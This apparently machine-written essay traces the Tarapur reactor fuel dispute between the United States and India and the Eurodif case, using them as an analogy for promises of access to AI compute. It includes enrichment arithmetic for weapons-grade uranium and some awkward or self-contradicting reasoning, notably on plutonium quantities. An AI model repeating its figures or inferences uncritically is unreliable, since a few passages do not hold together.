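# Broken nuclear fuel promises at Tarapur and Eurodif, and what they predict for guaranteed access to AI compute

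## Reactor fuel, AI compute and the promise of supply

A supply assurance is a promise, in a treaty, a contract or a public statement, that a buyer will keep receiving some critical input. In 1963 the United States promised to fuel India's reactors at Tarapur for their thirty-year life, then withheld the fuel after Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978. Iran paid for a tenth of Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but never received any uranium from it. Iran cancelled its purchases, and France later refused delivery. Governments and companies now make similar promises about compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems.

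### Why a reactor needs enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 per cent of it is U-235, and nearly all the rest is U-238. When a neutron splits a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. U-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own.

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons down. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons, so natural uranium cannot sustain the reaction and the fuel needs more U-235, usually 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent U-235 is called low-enriched uranium. A few designs do not need enriched fuel, notably Canada's CANDU reactor, which uses heavy water and runs on natural uranium.

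Operators must also refuel regularly, replacing about a third of the reactor core every 12 to 24 months, according to *The nuclear fuel cycle*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), estimates that a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 20,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a year. If a supplier stops delivering, the operator can keep running for a while on the fuel in the core and whatever it has in store. But it cannot simply borrow another reactor's fuel, because manufacturers tailor finished fuel assemblies to one reactor and its operating history, as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's study for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains.

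Yudin (2010) notes in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that a reactor can cost several billion dollars, while fuel makes up only a few per cent of the cost of its electricity. Because a lack of this comparatively cheap fuel can idle the whole plant, buyers worry more about certainty of supply than about price.

### Why a fuel plant can also make bomb material

Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium. Modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. The slightly heavier U-238 drifts to the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in U-235, and the operator passes that gas to the next machine in a long chain. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushed the gas through hundreds of porous barriers and used enormous amounts of electricity. American plants used this method through the Cold War, and so did Eurodif.

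The same machines can go on to weapons-grade material, usually 90 per cent U-235 or more. Holdren's arithmetic shows how short the remaining distance is. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the concentrations of U-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. With 0.3 per cent left in the waste:

- One kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 per cent takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 SWU.
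- One kilogram of bomb material at 93 per cent, starting from natural uranium, takes 202 SWU.
- The same kilogram of bomb material, starting from reactor fuel, takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and only 58 more SWU.

Making those 19.7 kilograms of fuel took about 144 SWU, or 71 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. The share is this high because making reactor fuel removes most of the unwanted U-238. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, and reactor fuel has 19.

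Fuelling one large reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year, the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. A simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, takes about 10,000 SWU. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for about fifteen gun-type bombs a year, or roughly twice as many of the more efficient implosion type.

Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. Some of the U-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. Reprocessing separates it chemically, for new fuel or for weapons. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. The Center puts the fissile plutonium in power reactors' spent fuel at about 1 per cent. At that share, 20,000 kilograms of spent fuel a year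 contains 200 kilograms, which contradicts the Center's claim that a bomb's worth would take very long to collect. The main obstacle is the reprocessing plant, which Holdren judges more demanding and more dangerous to build than an enrichment plant, and harder to hide. Fuel suppliers therefore often insist on "prior consent rights", a veto over what the buyer later does with the material.

### The treaty and the inspectors

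The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article II, every other member undertakes not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III it accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

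India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran remains a member, but on 12 November 2026 its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawing. According to Diao and Shadati (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the Assembly argued that repeated threats, above all against Iran's nuclear capability, showed that Iran could no longer place its hopes in the responsible international bodies.

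The IAEA uses safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors audit a country's records of its material, install tamper-proof seals and cameras in its plants, and make visits. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, known as full-scope safeguards. Countries outside the treaty accept them only on particular items, such as an imported reactor and its fuel, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. Much of the quarrel over Tarapur was about this difference, because the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (NNPA) of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

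### The bargain behind a supply assurance

The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium under safeguards. Yudin describes a country that does so as fully compliant yet only a "screwdriver turn" from a weapon. Suppliers that want fewer such countries have to offer something in return, and they have usually offered fuel. In the version the IAEA's experts set out in 2005, the buyer's government agrees to forgo its own enrichment plant, and the operators of existing plants guarantee to serve the buyer if its usual supplier refuses.

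The buyer carries most of the risk in this exchange because it gives up its alternative at the start, while the supplier delivers fuel one shipment at a time over the life of a reactor and can stop at any shipment. A buyer that changes its mind faces years of work. Yudin estimates that a newcomer would begin several decades behind the best centrifuge technology.

How much that risk matters depends on the buyer. For most countries, the market provides enough assurance of supply. The IAEA's experts cite a Finnish power plant that, within two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. But a country in political trouble with one large supplier may find that the others also refuse to sell to it, and there have never been many. Four firms held about 97 per cent of the enrichment market in 2010, by Yudin's count. Russia alone now provides about 44 per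 cent of the world's enrichment services, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). So the countries that most need a guarantee tend to be the ones that suppliers are most tempted to cut off.

Many buyers have also objected to giving up enrichment in exchange for guaranteed fuel. South Africa's energy minister warned of "another kind of cartel", and in June 2009 non-supplier states on the IAEA's governing board held up proposals for shared fuel reserves. By 2010, Yudin writes, governments broadly agreed that a buyer need not renounce enrichment to qualify for a guarantee. Suppliers would instead have to make foreign fuel attractive enough that the buyer chose not to enrich. In practice the bargain remains, but the buyer's side of it is unwritten, and it depends more on whether the buyer believes the supplier's promise.

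### Who can break the promise

A treaty between two governments, with a supply contract under it, promised fuel to Tarapur. Even a fuel maker that is willing to deliver may fail, because enriched uranium can leave its country only with government approval. Officials can break the promise by refusing an export licence or delaying a decision on the application. Legislators can break it by changing the conditions for a licence, as Congress did with the NNPA. *Looking Back* (Squassoni, 2008) describes the act as an effort to tighten the criteria for nuclear cooperation. The buyer can object that a treaty binds the whole state, but it has little means of compelling a shipment.

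Part-ownership of a foreign plant does not guarantee that fuel will be delivered. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains the Eurodif model, in which the partners financed a plant in France and were to take its output, while the technology stayed with the French. The article credits co-ownership with "strong assurances of supply", but it also records that Iran received no fuel. Eurodif operated under French legislation alone, and the IAEA's experts observe that, without a binding international agreement, a state is free to change or repeal its own legislation. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, rests on a treaty that gives its three governments equal standing. A shareholder in a plant like Eurodif has a claim on the company but no right to export uranium, and the host government can refuse export regardless of the shareholding. The partner can also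 break the arrangement, by cancelling its orders or ceasing to pay.

A shared reserve, or fuel bank, is a stock of low-enriched uranium for buyers whose normal supply stops for political reasons. Its reliability depends on where the stock is held and who decides to release it. In a "virtual" bank, suppliers keep the uranium at home and pledge to hand it over when asked, so the material stays in the countries that worried buyers trust least, as the IAEA's experts concede. A physical stock under the agency's control avoids that problem, but any guarantee from the agency needs the approval of its Board of Governors, a body of member governments. Someone must also rule that the buyer is in good standing and the cutoff unjustified, which is often the point in dispute. The agency's own reserve consists of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most about 4.95 per cent, the form that leaves an enrichment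 plant, so a buyer still needs a manufacturer to turn it into fuel assemblies, and that manufacturer's government could also block supply.

### Compute and its three forms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, beside data and algorithms. Compute is the easiest of the three to withhold, because data and algorithms can be copied freely, whereas AI chips, the high-end processors in data centres, are physical objects made by a very concentrated industry. Some steps in making them depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

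The same paper compares fabricating chips and training models on them to mining uranium and enriching it. Sastry and colleagues admit that the parallel is inexact, because a chip does the processing rather than being processed. One chip is more like one centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This difference matters for supply promises because a buyer's chips keep working after the seller stops supplying them, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel and needs more.

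A buyer can get compute by owning chips, renting cloud capacity, or using a model that its developer hosts. These options differ sharply in what a supplier can stop after delivery.

When a buyer owns its chips, the supplier can refuse the next order and withhold repairs and software updates, but it ordinarily cannot switch off the machines already in the buyer's building. That would require a control built into the hardware, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues discussed "hardware-based remote enforcement" only as one of several exploratory ideas. The owner's main risk is that its chips become outdated as newer ones do the same work for less money.

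A provider of rented capacity can close the buyer's account, or its government can order it to, and the buyer then keeps only the data and software it has copied. A hosted model leaves the buyer with even less, because the model stays with the developer. If the developer rents its chips, the buyer can also lose access when the developer is cut off. But a buyer who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, has a copy that no one can recall, and running it takes far less compute than training it did. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to this.

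A reactor operator who loses a supplier thus has months to find another, and an owner of chips probably has years. A customer of a cloud service or a hosted model may get no notice, so a promise of access matters more to them than it did to buyers of uranium. Few buyers of compute have signed a pledge like the one not to enrich uranium. They become dependent because they rent instead of building. Their counterpart to a home enrichment plant is a chip supply chain without American parts, and Sastry and colleagues note that American export controls on chips give other countries a reason to build one.

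It is hard to establish whether a broken supply promise leads a country to enrich its own uranium. The IAEA's experts listed "unfavourable experiences in the past" among the motives for enriching at home, along with economic independence, national prestige and commercial advantage, and added that none, some or all of these might apply to any given country. A government that wants a weapon has every reason to cite these motives instead. When the fuel stopped, India and Iran may have learned to distrust one supplier or all foreign supply, or they may have gained a good argument for what they already meant to do.

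## Tarapur: the American promise and the cutoff, 1963 to 1982

Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay (now Mumbai), has two American-supplied 200-megawatt light-water reactors. The United States lent India $72 million to build them, at 0.75 per cent interest over forty years, and India had repaid $11 million by 1980. Those figures come from the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of hearings at which American officials disagreed over whether to keep fuelling the station.

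### The bargain of 1963

The agreement entered into force on 25 October 1963 and had a term of thirty years, the expected life of the reactors. The United States undertook to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed. In return, India undertook to:

- run the reactors on American fuel only;
- keep the fuel under safeguards, which the IAEA applied under a further agreement of January 1971;
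- use the fuel and equipment only for peaceful purposes, and not for "atomic weapons or for any other military purpose";
- transfer nothing to a third country without American consent.

A separate clause, quoted in the State Department paper *Export License Application Analysis* (Nosenzo, 1980), allowed Indian plants to reprocess Tarapur fuel "upon a joint determination of the Parties" about safeguards. India had a reprocessing plant at Tarapur, but Washington told the Indian government that it could not yet determine that safeguards would work there. Although the clause concerned only whether inspectors could do their job, in practice it gave the United States what American officials themselves called a veto.

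Another clause limited India's fuel stock to one full load for the station, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for its "efficient and continuous operation". So India gave up other suppliers and had no right to build a large reserve in case its only supplier stopped deliveries.

A sales contract followed on 17 May 1966. Its Article XI required India to comply with American law on the ownership and supply of nuclear material, including later changes in that law. A 1971 amendment made India responsible for obtaining all the necessary licences. Congress changed the law in 1978. By 11 September of that year, India had received about 5,050 of the 14,500 kilograms of U-235 due by 1993, according to an Indian letter included in *Correction Notice to SECY-80-238* (Shea, 1980).

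### The explosion of May 1974

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor needed heavy water, and the United States had sold India some for it in 1956. Neither supplier had required inspections, relying instead on an understanding that India would use the reactor and the water for peaceful purposes.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said that it had kept its word. Washington had already rejected that reading in a 1970 diplomatic note, which stated that no American material could go into any nuclear explosive. India's ambassador, T. N. Kaul, also claimed that the device was entirely Indian in material, technology and personnel. The State Department at first supported this claim but later had to withdraw its support. By 1980 the department said in a fact sheet that the test had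 "most likely" used some American heavy water.

No fuel from Tarapur went into the device, but the test exposed a gap in the 1963 agreement, which ruled out weapons and military uses but did not mention explosions described as peaceful. The United States therefore asked for a clarification, and in 1974 India promised in writing that material supplied to Tarapur or produced there would be "devoted exclusively to the needs of that Station" unless both governments agreed otherwise. Deliveries continued. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired one of the two committees at the 1980 hearings, considered the American failure to protest India's use of the heavy water a major concession that had won nothing in return.

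### How the 1978 law worked

Exports of reactor fuel need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency run by five commissioners. It had been issuing opinions on Tarapur since 1976. The NNPA, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978, rewrote the commission's instructions by amending the Atomic Energy Act. An application then had to go through these steps:

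1. The State Department gives the government's view of the proposed export.
2. The NRC checks it against the six conditions in section 127. The buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on the goods, use them for no nuclear explosive, protect them physically, and neither pass them on nor reprocess them without American approval. The sixth condition extends these rules to anything the buyer makes with sensitive American technology.
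3. Once a grace period has passed, the NRC also applies section 128, which requires full-scope safeguards.
4. If the commissioners cannot find that the conditions are met, they cannot reject the application. Section 126 requires them to send it to the president, who may authorise the export if withholding it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would endanger national security.
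5. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session in which both chambers, voting together against the president, can overturn the order.

The president could also waive the full-scope condition before the NRC took up a case, again subject to Congress.

The House committee named India and South Africa as the countries the full-scope condition would affect most. India had put Tarapur and its other imported plants under safeguards, but it refused to open the several plants it had built itself to inspectors until every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same. The grace period gave negotiators two years to change India's mind, but they failed.

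### Two loads get through

The commission split two to two on the first Tarapur application it considered under the new law, and on 24 April 1978 it passed the case to Carter. He authorised the export three days later. On 12 July the House voted 227 to 181 against overturning his decision, and the Senate did not vote. India received 7.6 tonnes of enriched uranium that month. By the following spring the commission had considered more than a hundred major export applications, and this was the only one it had referred to the president.

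The commissioners did not approve the licence for the next load, 16.8 tonnes, until 23 March 1979, when they voted three to two in favour. By then the Nuclear Fuel Complex, the factory in Hyderabad that made fuel assemblies for Tarapur, had been out of fresh uranium since mid-December. John Ahearne, who later became chairman, said he voted for the licence because of the conduct of India's prime minister, Morarji Desai. Under Desai, he wrote, India had become the only country to explode a nuclear device and then turn away from nuclear weapons.

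The two dissenters, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, thought the approval ignored what would happen a year later, in March 1980, when the new law would stop the fuel supply unless India gave way on safeguards. Successive Indian governments had said that India's obligations lasted only as long as the American supply did, so India might then consider itself free of all controls on the fuel it had already received. The dissenters thought the commission therefore could not honestly find that India's assurances would hold, and should leave that risk to the president.

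| Application | Uranium | Commission's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSNM-1060 | 7.6 tonnes | Tied 2–2; referred 24 April 1978 | Carter authorised it on 27 April; the fuel arrived in July |
| XSNM-1222 | 16.8 tonnes | Approved 3–2, 23 March 1979 | Licence issued the same day |
| XSNM-1379 | 19.9 tonnes | Referred 16 May 1980 | Carter authorised it on 19 June |
| XSNM-1569 | 19.9 tonnes | Referred 16 May 1980 | Carter authorised it on 19 June |

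### Twenty-one months for one year's fuel

The last two applications each covered 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium, roughly a year's supply. Official papers give different dates for when India's agent, Edlow International, filed the earlier one, XSNM-1379. Nosenzo and the draft of the commission's order among Shea's papers give 1 November 1977. The revised order of June 1980 and the State Department's later legal memo give 20 September 1978.

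The 1978 date is almost certainly right. In the letter of 11 September 1978, India asked for deliveries totalling 19,760 kilograms, within half a per cent of the amount in the application, and told Edlow to apply for the licence. Edlow is very unlikely to have applied ten months before being told to. The 1977 date may belong to the previous application, XSNM-1222, which was already pending according to the same letter.

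India had asked to receive the uranium between March and August 1979. The State Department recommended approval on 28 March 1979, and the commission responded with questions about India's nuclear policy, which the department answered in July. Desai's government then fell. On 15 August the commission asked how the change of government affected the application, and in October it sent a reminder. The department replied on 7 May 1980, almost nine months after the question and two months after the grace period had ended. Carter gave his authorisation in June, twenty-one months after the application.

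Export delays also affected spare parts. In May 1979 General Electric applied to send Tarapur six neutron detectors, worth $112,000, which operators use to calibrate a reactor's power monitors. In October the company warned that the station had only one spare, which it was about to install, and that leaving Tarapur without more "clearly would not be in the interest of public health and safety". By January 1980 there were no spares, one reactor was down for refuelling and two of its detectors were due for replacement. General Electric had the new ones packed and ready to ship by air. The commission sent that application to Carter in May, along with the fuel applications.

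### The quarrel over the deadline

Section 128 applied the full-scope condition to every application filed after 10 September 1979. It also covered earlier applications if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. Edlow had filed both Tarapur applications before September 1979, but neither load had left by March 1980.

James Michel, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, argued that "would occur" referred to the applicant's planned shipping date. Congress had written "is filed" for one deadline and "would occur" for the other, and he thought the difference was deliberate. The Senate committee had explained that the March date was meant to stop exporters from filing many applications in the final month to cover years of future deliveries. But each of India's applications covered one year's fuel and proposed shipment before March 1980, and only Washington's delays had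 made the shipments late.

The NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1980), called the State Department's position "not defensible" in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*. He wrote that Congress had wanted a fixed date, and that going by the planned shipping date could produce absurd results. For example, an application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa had been pending since 1975. On the State Department's reading, the government could approve it in 1985 without full-scope safeguards, because the exporter had once hoped to ship before 1980. The act already provided a presidential waiver for hard cases.

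Both lawyers cited Joseph Nye, the State Department official who had handled the bill. In 1977 Nye had complained to Congress of an "18-month guillotine", and the commission adopted the word to describe what Congress had intended. Michel answered that Nye had been objecting to an earlier version, which Congress then softened. That is a fair answer, but it does not explain what Nye told two committees in May 1978, after the act had passed. He said then that a buyer must have all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards within two years to be supplied after that time. The act's text is ambiguous. In March 1980 another of the commission's lawyers, advising on a shipment to Spain, had called the question "extremely close".

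On 16 May 1980 the commissioners voted four to nil that the applications did not meet the law. The fifth member, Richard Kennedy, was absent but would have joined them. They also found that section 127 was not satisfied, because India's assurances depended on continued American supply. Ahearne, whose trust in Desai had been decisive a year earlier, noted that Indira Gandhi was back as prime minister and had not ruled out further "peaceful nuclear experiments". The commissioners took no position on whether Carter should send the fuel, though Kennedy thought he should.

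Carter could lawfully override them whichever reading of the deadline was correct, but the reading affected what his approval would mean for other countries. If the full-scope condition applied, he was waiving the central requirement of a new law for the country whose bomb test had largely prompted it. If it did not, he was approving the last fuel loads of the grace period and setting no precedent. That gave the State Department a strong reason to prefer its own reading.

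At the U.S. Senate hearings, Senator Charles Percy of Illinois raised India's complaint with the witnesses. India said it had applied in plenty of time and the United States was to blame for the delay. Bickwit's memo supports that complaint more than he intended. He refused to backdate the licences because, he said, no clerical error had caused the delay. The U.S. government had negotiated with India for months over full-scope safeguards before choosing to submit its views. So the delay was at least partly a decision to withhold the fuel while negotiators sought concessions in return.

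### Did India need the fuel?

Gilinsky said that India already had enough fuel to run the reactors until the beginning of 1983, and that the two loads would extend this to about 1985. The State Department replied that the fuel would last that long only because India was running the reactors below full power.

The commission's staff had calculated India's fuel stock in June 1979, including the 16.8 tonnes approved that March. India had 97 finished fuel assemblies and enough uranium for about 260 more. That would cover about six refuellings if operators replaced 60 assemblies each time, in line with recent practice. One reactor could therefore run until December 1982 and the other until May 1983.

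But the best rate for these reactors was 85 assemblies per refuelling. The State Department told the commission that replacing only 60 to 65 a year had cut power to about 70 per cent of the design level, and that India had chosen the lower rate largely because it could not be sure of new fuel. At 85, the same stock would last for about four refuellings instead of six, or one fewer for each reactor. Since the staff allowed fifteen months per cycle, the fuel would have run out between September 1981 and February 1982. Gilinsky's date was right only if India kept rationing fuel.

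A recent shortage of storage space for spent fuel at Tarapur may also have contributed to the rationing, since it would discourage operators from unloading assemblies early. The staff noted that the State Department had left this shortage out. Still, India said it had put only 49 new assemblies into one reactor in March 1979, instead of about 70, because shipments were late and uncertain.

The Hyderabad factory needed uranium long before the reactors needed finished fuel. The staff calculated that the XSNM-1379 load had to leave by air by August 1980 to keep the factory working normally, but could wait until February 1982 if only the reactors counted. The 1963 agreement referred to the efficient and continuous operation of the power station and did not mention a factory, but the State Department read the American obligation as covering the factory's normal production too.

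Senator John Glenn of Ohio, the act's main sponsor in the Senate, drew the opposite conclusion from the same clause. He argued that if India did not need the XSNM-1569 load yet, sending it might exceed the agreement's limit on stocks. Ahearne agreed that this load could wait until about September 1981, though he thought the two governments had to judge India's needs jointly. State Department officials also gave inconsistent estimates. Gerard Smith, the department's non-proliferation ambassador, told the senators that the two loads together would last until about 1983. Six weeks earlier Nosenzo had said 1985, which was close to Gilinsky's estimate.

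On these figures, India could safely have waited a year for the later load. The case for the earlier load was good, because a buyer that has to run at 70 per cent of power to stretch its fuel stock is not getting the efficient and continuous operation that the agreement described.

### Who broke the agreement?

India maintained that it had kept the 1963 agreement and that the United States was bound to do the same. In May 1980 the State Department (1980) told the commission that India would go on meeting its obligations "as long as the United States meets its obligations under the agreement". India had not promised full-scope safeguards in 1963. Congress added that condition fifteen years into the thirty-year agreement, and India had no say in the decision.

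In their March 1979 dissent, Gilinsky and Bradford argued that the 1966 sales contract obliged India to comply with changes in American law on the supply of nuclear material, and that the full-scope condition was such a change. If India refused the condition, they argued, it would be out of compliance, and the United States would owe no fuel until India accepted it.

This is a plausible reading of the contract alone. But the two governments wrote the contract to carry out the agreement, and on the dissenters' reading the United States could cancel its side of the agreement at any time by passing a statute. That would leave little of the guarantee for which India had given up every other supplier. The commission never adopted the argument. Ahearne told the senators that the commission's legal analysis in 1980 had not gone far into the question of breach, because the deadline settled the case.

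Other critics said that India had broken its word first. Senator Alan Cranston of California pointed to the heavy water of 1956, which India had used for the 1974 test after Washington had warned it not to. The Americans had a strong case on that point, but the heavy water came under a different contract, for a different reactor, and the State Department told the commission in writing that India had adhered to the Tarapur agreement. The United States had also kept delivering fuel for five years after the test and had accepted a new written promise about how India would use it. That made it hard to argue in 1980 that the test had released Washington from its promise to supply fuel.

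The evidence therefore favours India on the narrow legal question. Congress changed the terms of an agreement that India had kept, by the State Department's own account. It did so because of India's 1974 nuclear test, which also led many Americans to feel that they owed India little.

### The spent fuel as leverage

By 1980 the United States had sent Tarapur more than 200 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The spent fuel, still in India, contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 125 bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms for a first bomb. India could not lawfully separate the plutonium without American agreement, but it said it would no longer be bound by this restriction if the fuel stopped.

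Henry Rowen, a professor of public management at Stanford University, told the U.S. Senate committees that this was "blackmail". The plutonium was a hostage, he said, and the ransom was more fuel, which would produce more plutonium. By 1993 India would have two tonnes of it, the agreement would expire, and by Rowen's reading the United States would have no remaining rights over the material. Gilinsky likewise argued that if Washington gave in because it feared what India might do with 100 bombs' worth of plutonium, it would be twice as worried by 200, with less fuel left to offer. The argument for supplying these two loads would therefore apply to every load until 1993.

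"Blackmail" is a harsh word, since under ordinary contract rules, when one party stops performing, the other may stop too. Rowen's criticism is stronger when applied to India's refusal to promise, as Gilinsky and Bradford had asked, that safeguards and the ban on explosive use would survive any interruption of supply. A government with no interest in using that plutonium for bombs would have given up only leverage by making that promise.

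This leverage existed because the 1963 agreement did not require India to return the spent fuel. The Soviet Union generally required its customers to return theirs, and Rowen suggested that a Soviet supplier for India might be safer. He preferred that Congress approve the shipments only if India returned the spent fuel. In exchange, the United States could write off part of the Tarapur loan. American officials had considered a return about two years earlier but dropped the idea, partly because of a shortage of shipping casks and partly because nobody wanted the waste stored in the United States.

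### Carter's override and the end of American supply

Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, announced Carter's decision to the senators on 19 June 1980. He argued mainly that if the fuel stopped, India might reprocess the spent fuel and run Tarapur on the plutonium, or expel the inspectors, which the State Department said would be the first withdrawal of IAEA safeguards anywhere. India could also claim the right to pass the material to another country. Joseph Hendrie, another of the commissioners, thought India was more likely to use the plutonium in reactors than in explosives, but he agreed that a refusal would increase the pressure to reprocess.

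Christopher also did not want the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, to supply India's energy as well as its arms. Moscow had just sold India $1.6 billion of arms on easy terms, and the State Department said the Soviets had already offered to fuel Tarapur.

The department also warned that a cutoff would strengthen those "in India and in other countries" who wanted a full fuel cycle of their own, free of foreign suppliers and inspectors. Commissioner Kennedy had written much the same in his opinion. Rowen doubted that India's case would frighten other countries. In his experience, Japanese and European officials saw a clear difference between their own position and India's, and some had told him that continued shipments to India made American policy look unserious. Both sides offered only impressions, but the State Department was dealing with a buyer that ran its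 reactors at reduced power because it did not trust the next delivery, and that was pressing for permission to reprocess spent fuel.

Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked whether the same reasons would also justify the next year's shipments. Christopher conceded that they would. He would not rule out further supply, but he promised that the administration would never claim the grace period for an application filed after 10 September 1979. Any later shipment would therefore need an explicit waiver of the full-scope condition, and Congress could vote on each one.

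The House voted 298 to 98 on 18 September 1980 to block Carter's order, but six days later the Senate backed him by 48 to 46. Blocking the order required both chambers, so it stood. Despite the 1963 agreement, a fuel supply that depended on a vote that close was no longer much of an assurance. India still refused full-scope safeguards, and Congress did not relax the law. In July 1982 Indira Gandhi came to Washington, where she and President Ronald Reagan agreed that France would fuel Tarapur instead.

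## India after the cutoff: new suppliers and written guarantees

Only one of the two loads that Carter authorised in June 1980 reached India. P. V. Narasimha Rao, the external affairs minister, confirmed this to the upper house of parliament in October 1982, three months after Reagan and Gandhi had announced that France would take over as supplier. In the same debate, recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), Rao explained why India had not ended the 1963 agreement. He said it had elements "advantageous to us", which India wanted to keep until 1993 if it could, and he did not want to face the consequences of ending it unilaterally before he had tried everything else.

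### How France took over

Under the July plan, France would replace the United States as supplier, and the rest of the 1963 agreement would stand, along with the 1971 safeguards agreement that followed from it. India would get fuel on the old terms. Washington would be released from a promise that American law prevented it from keeping, without conceding that India was free of its own obligations.

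France then began to hesitate. It belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed in response to India's 1974 test. Members had agreed to ask for safeguards that outlast the supply agreement ("perpetuity") and that also cover the material, and any plutonium made from it, in other plants ("pursuit"). *From Russia, with love, a nuclear offer*, an October 1982 newspaper report in Papers Past, attributed the breakdown of the September talks to these rules. Rao told members of parliament that France did not object to India reprocessing the spent fuel but wanted some safeguards to continue after 1993. India had already refused the United States on that point and would refuse France too.

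Several members were unimpressed. Piloo Mody called it "somewhat childish" to keep demanding that a country meet its obligations after it had said it would not, and wanted India to make the fuel itself. Jaswant Singh pointed out that India had been seeking French fuel for its experimental breeder reactor at Kalpakkam for six to eight years and still did not have it.

France gave way on 27 November, when it and India agreed that the existing safeguards would cover the French fuel and that they would consult about any further arrangements during the life of the 1963 agreement. Three days later, India and the United States exchanged notes in New Delhi. The United Nations treaty register entry, *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*, lists the exchange as an amendment to the 1963 agreement.

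It is not clear why Paris dropped its conditions, but India was buying French Mirage fighters at the time. *Indo-French Ties*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that India would have bought the aircraft anyway, but found it hard to believe that the French had no "other considerations". That is only a suspicion, though a reasonable one.

The notes did not settle either of the old disputes, over reprocessing American fuel and over safeguards after 1993. An earlier editorial, Girilal Jain Archive's *Making A Mess*, complained that the reprocessing dispute had broken out again within hours of the Washington announcement, and that India had released the Americans from their duty to supply without settling it. The criticism was fair, because India's best argument for reprocessing freely was that the United States had stopped delivering fuel, and having France supply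 it instead greatly weakened that argument.

### Fuel without interruption, but less power

French uranium arrived in May 1983. According to *Fuel for Controversy*, by the Indian journalist Kanavi (1993), it came as uranium hexafluoride gas, which the Hyderabad factory turned into powder, pellets and finished rods. In Tarapur's early days the United States had sent finished rods, so India was now doing more of the work itself.

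Neither reactor appears ever to have shut down for lack of fuel, but the shortage reduced their output. In the October 1982 debate, one member said the station was running at 40 to 50 per cent of capacity and cited Gandhi's estimate that the fuel would last until 1984. Spare parts were a separate problem. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *Who's a Nuclear Threat* (1983) records that the American secretary of state, George Shultz, gave assurances about them in 1983, but Kanavi still attributed the reactors' downgrading from 210 to 160 megawatts each to an American embargo on parts.

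France supplied uranium for ten years. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and then asked India for full-scope safeguards. When India refused, France decided to stop supplying once the 1963 agreement expired on 24 October 1993. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that some Indian officials saw the announcement as a ploy to make India sign the treaty. India had now lost a second supplier over the same demand, but France, unlike the United States, delivered for the whole agreed term before refusing to renew.

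### What happened to the spent fuel

India held that the agreement's expiry left it free to do as it liked with the American spent fuel, as Rowen had warned the senators in 1980.

India instead extended safeguards through exchanges of letters with the IAEA on 1 October and 1 December 1993. A longer-lasting arrangement, the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), replaced these in March 1994. R. Chidambaram, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, told Kanavi that India wanted to put Tarapur's plutonium back into the plant under safeguards, and that nothing could be more peaceful.

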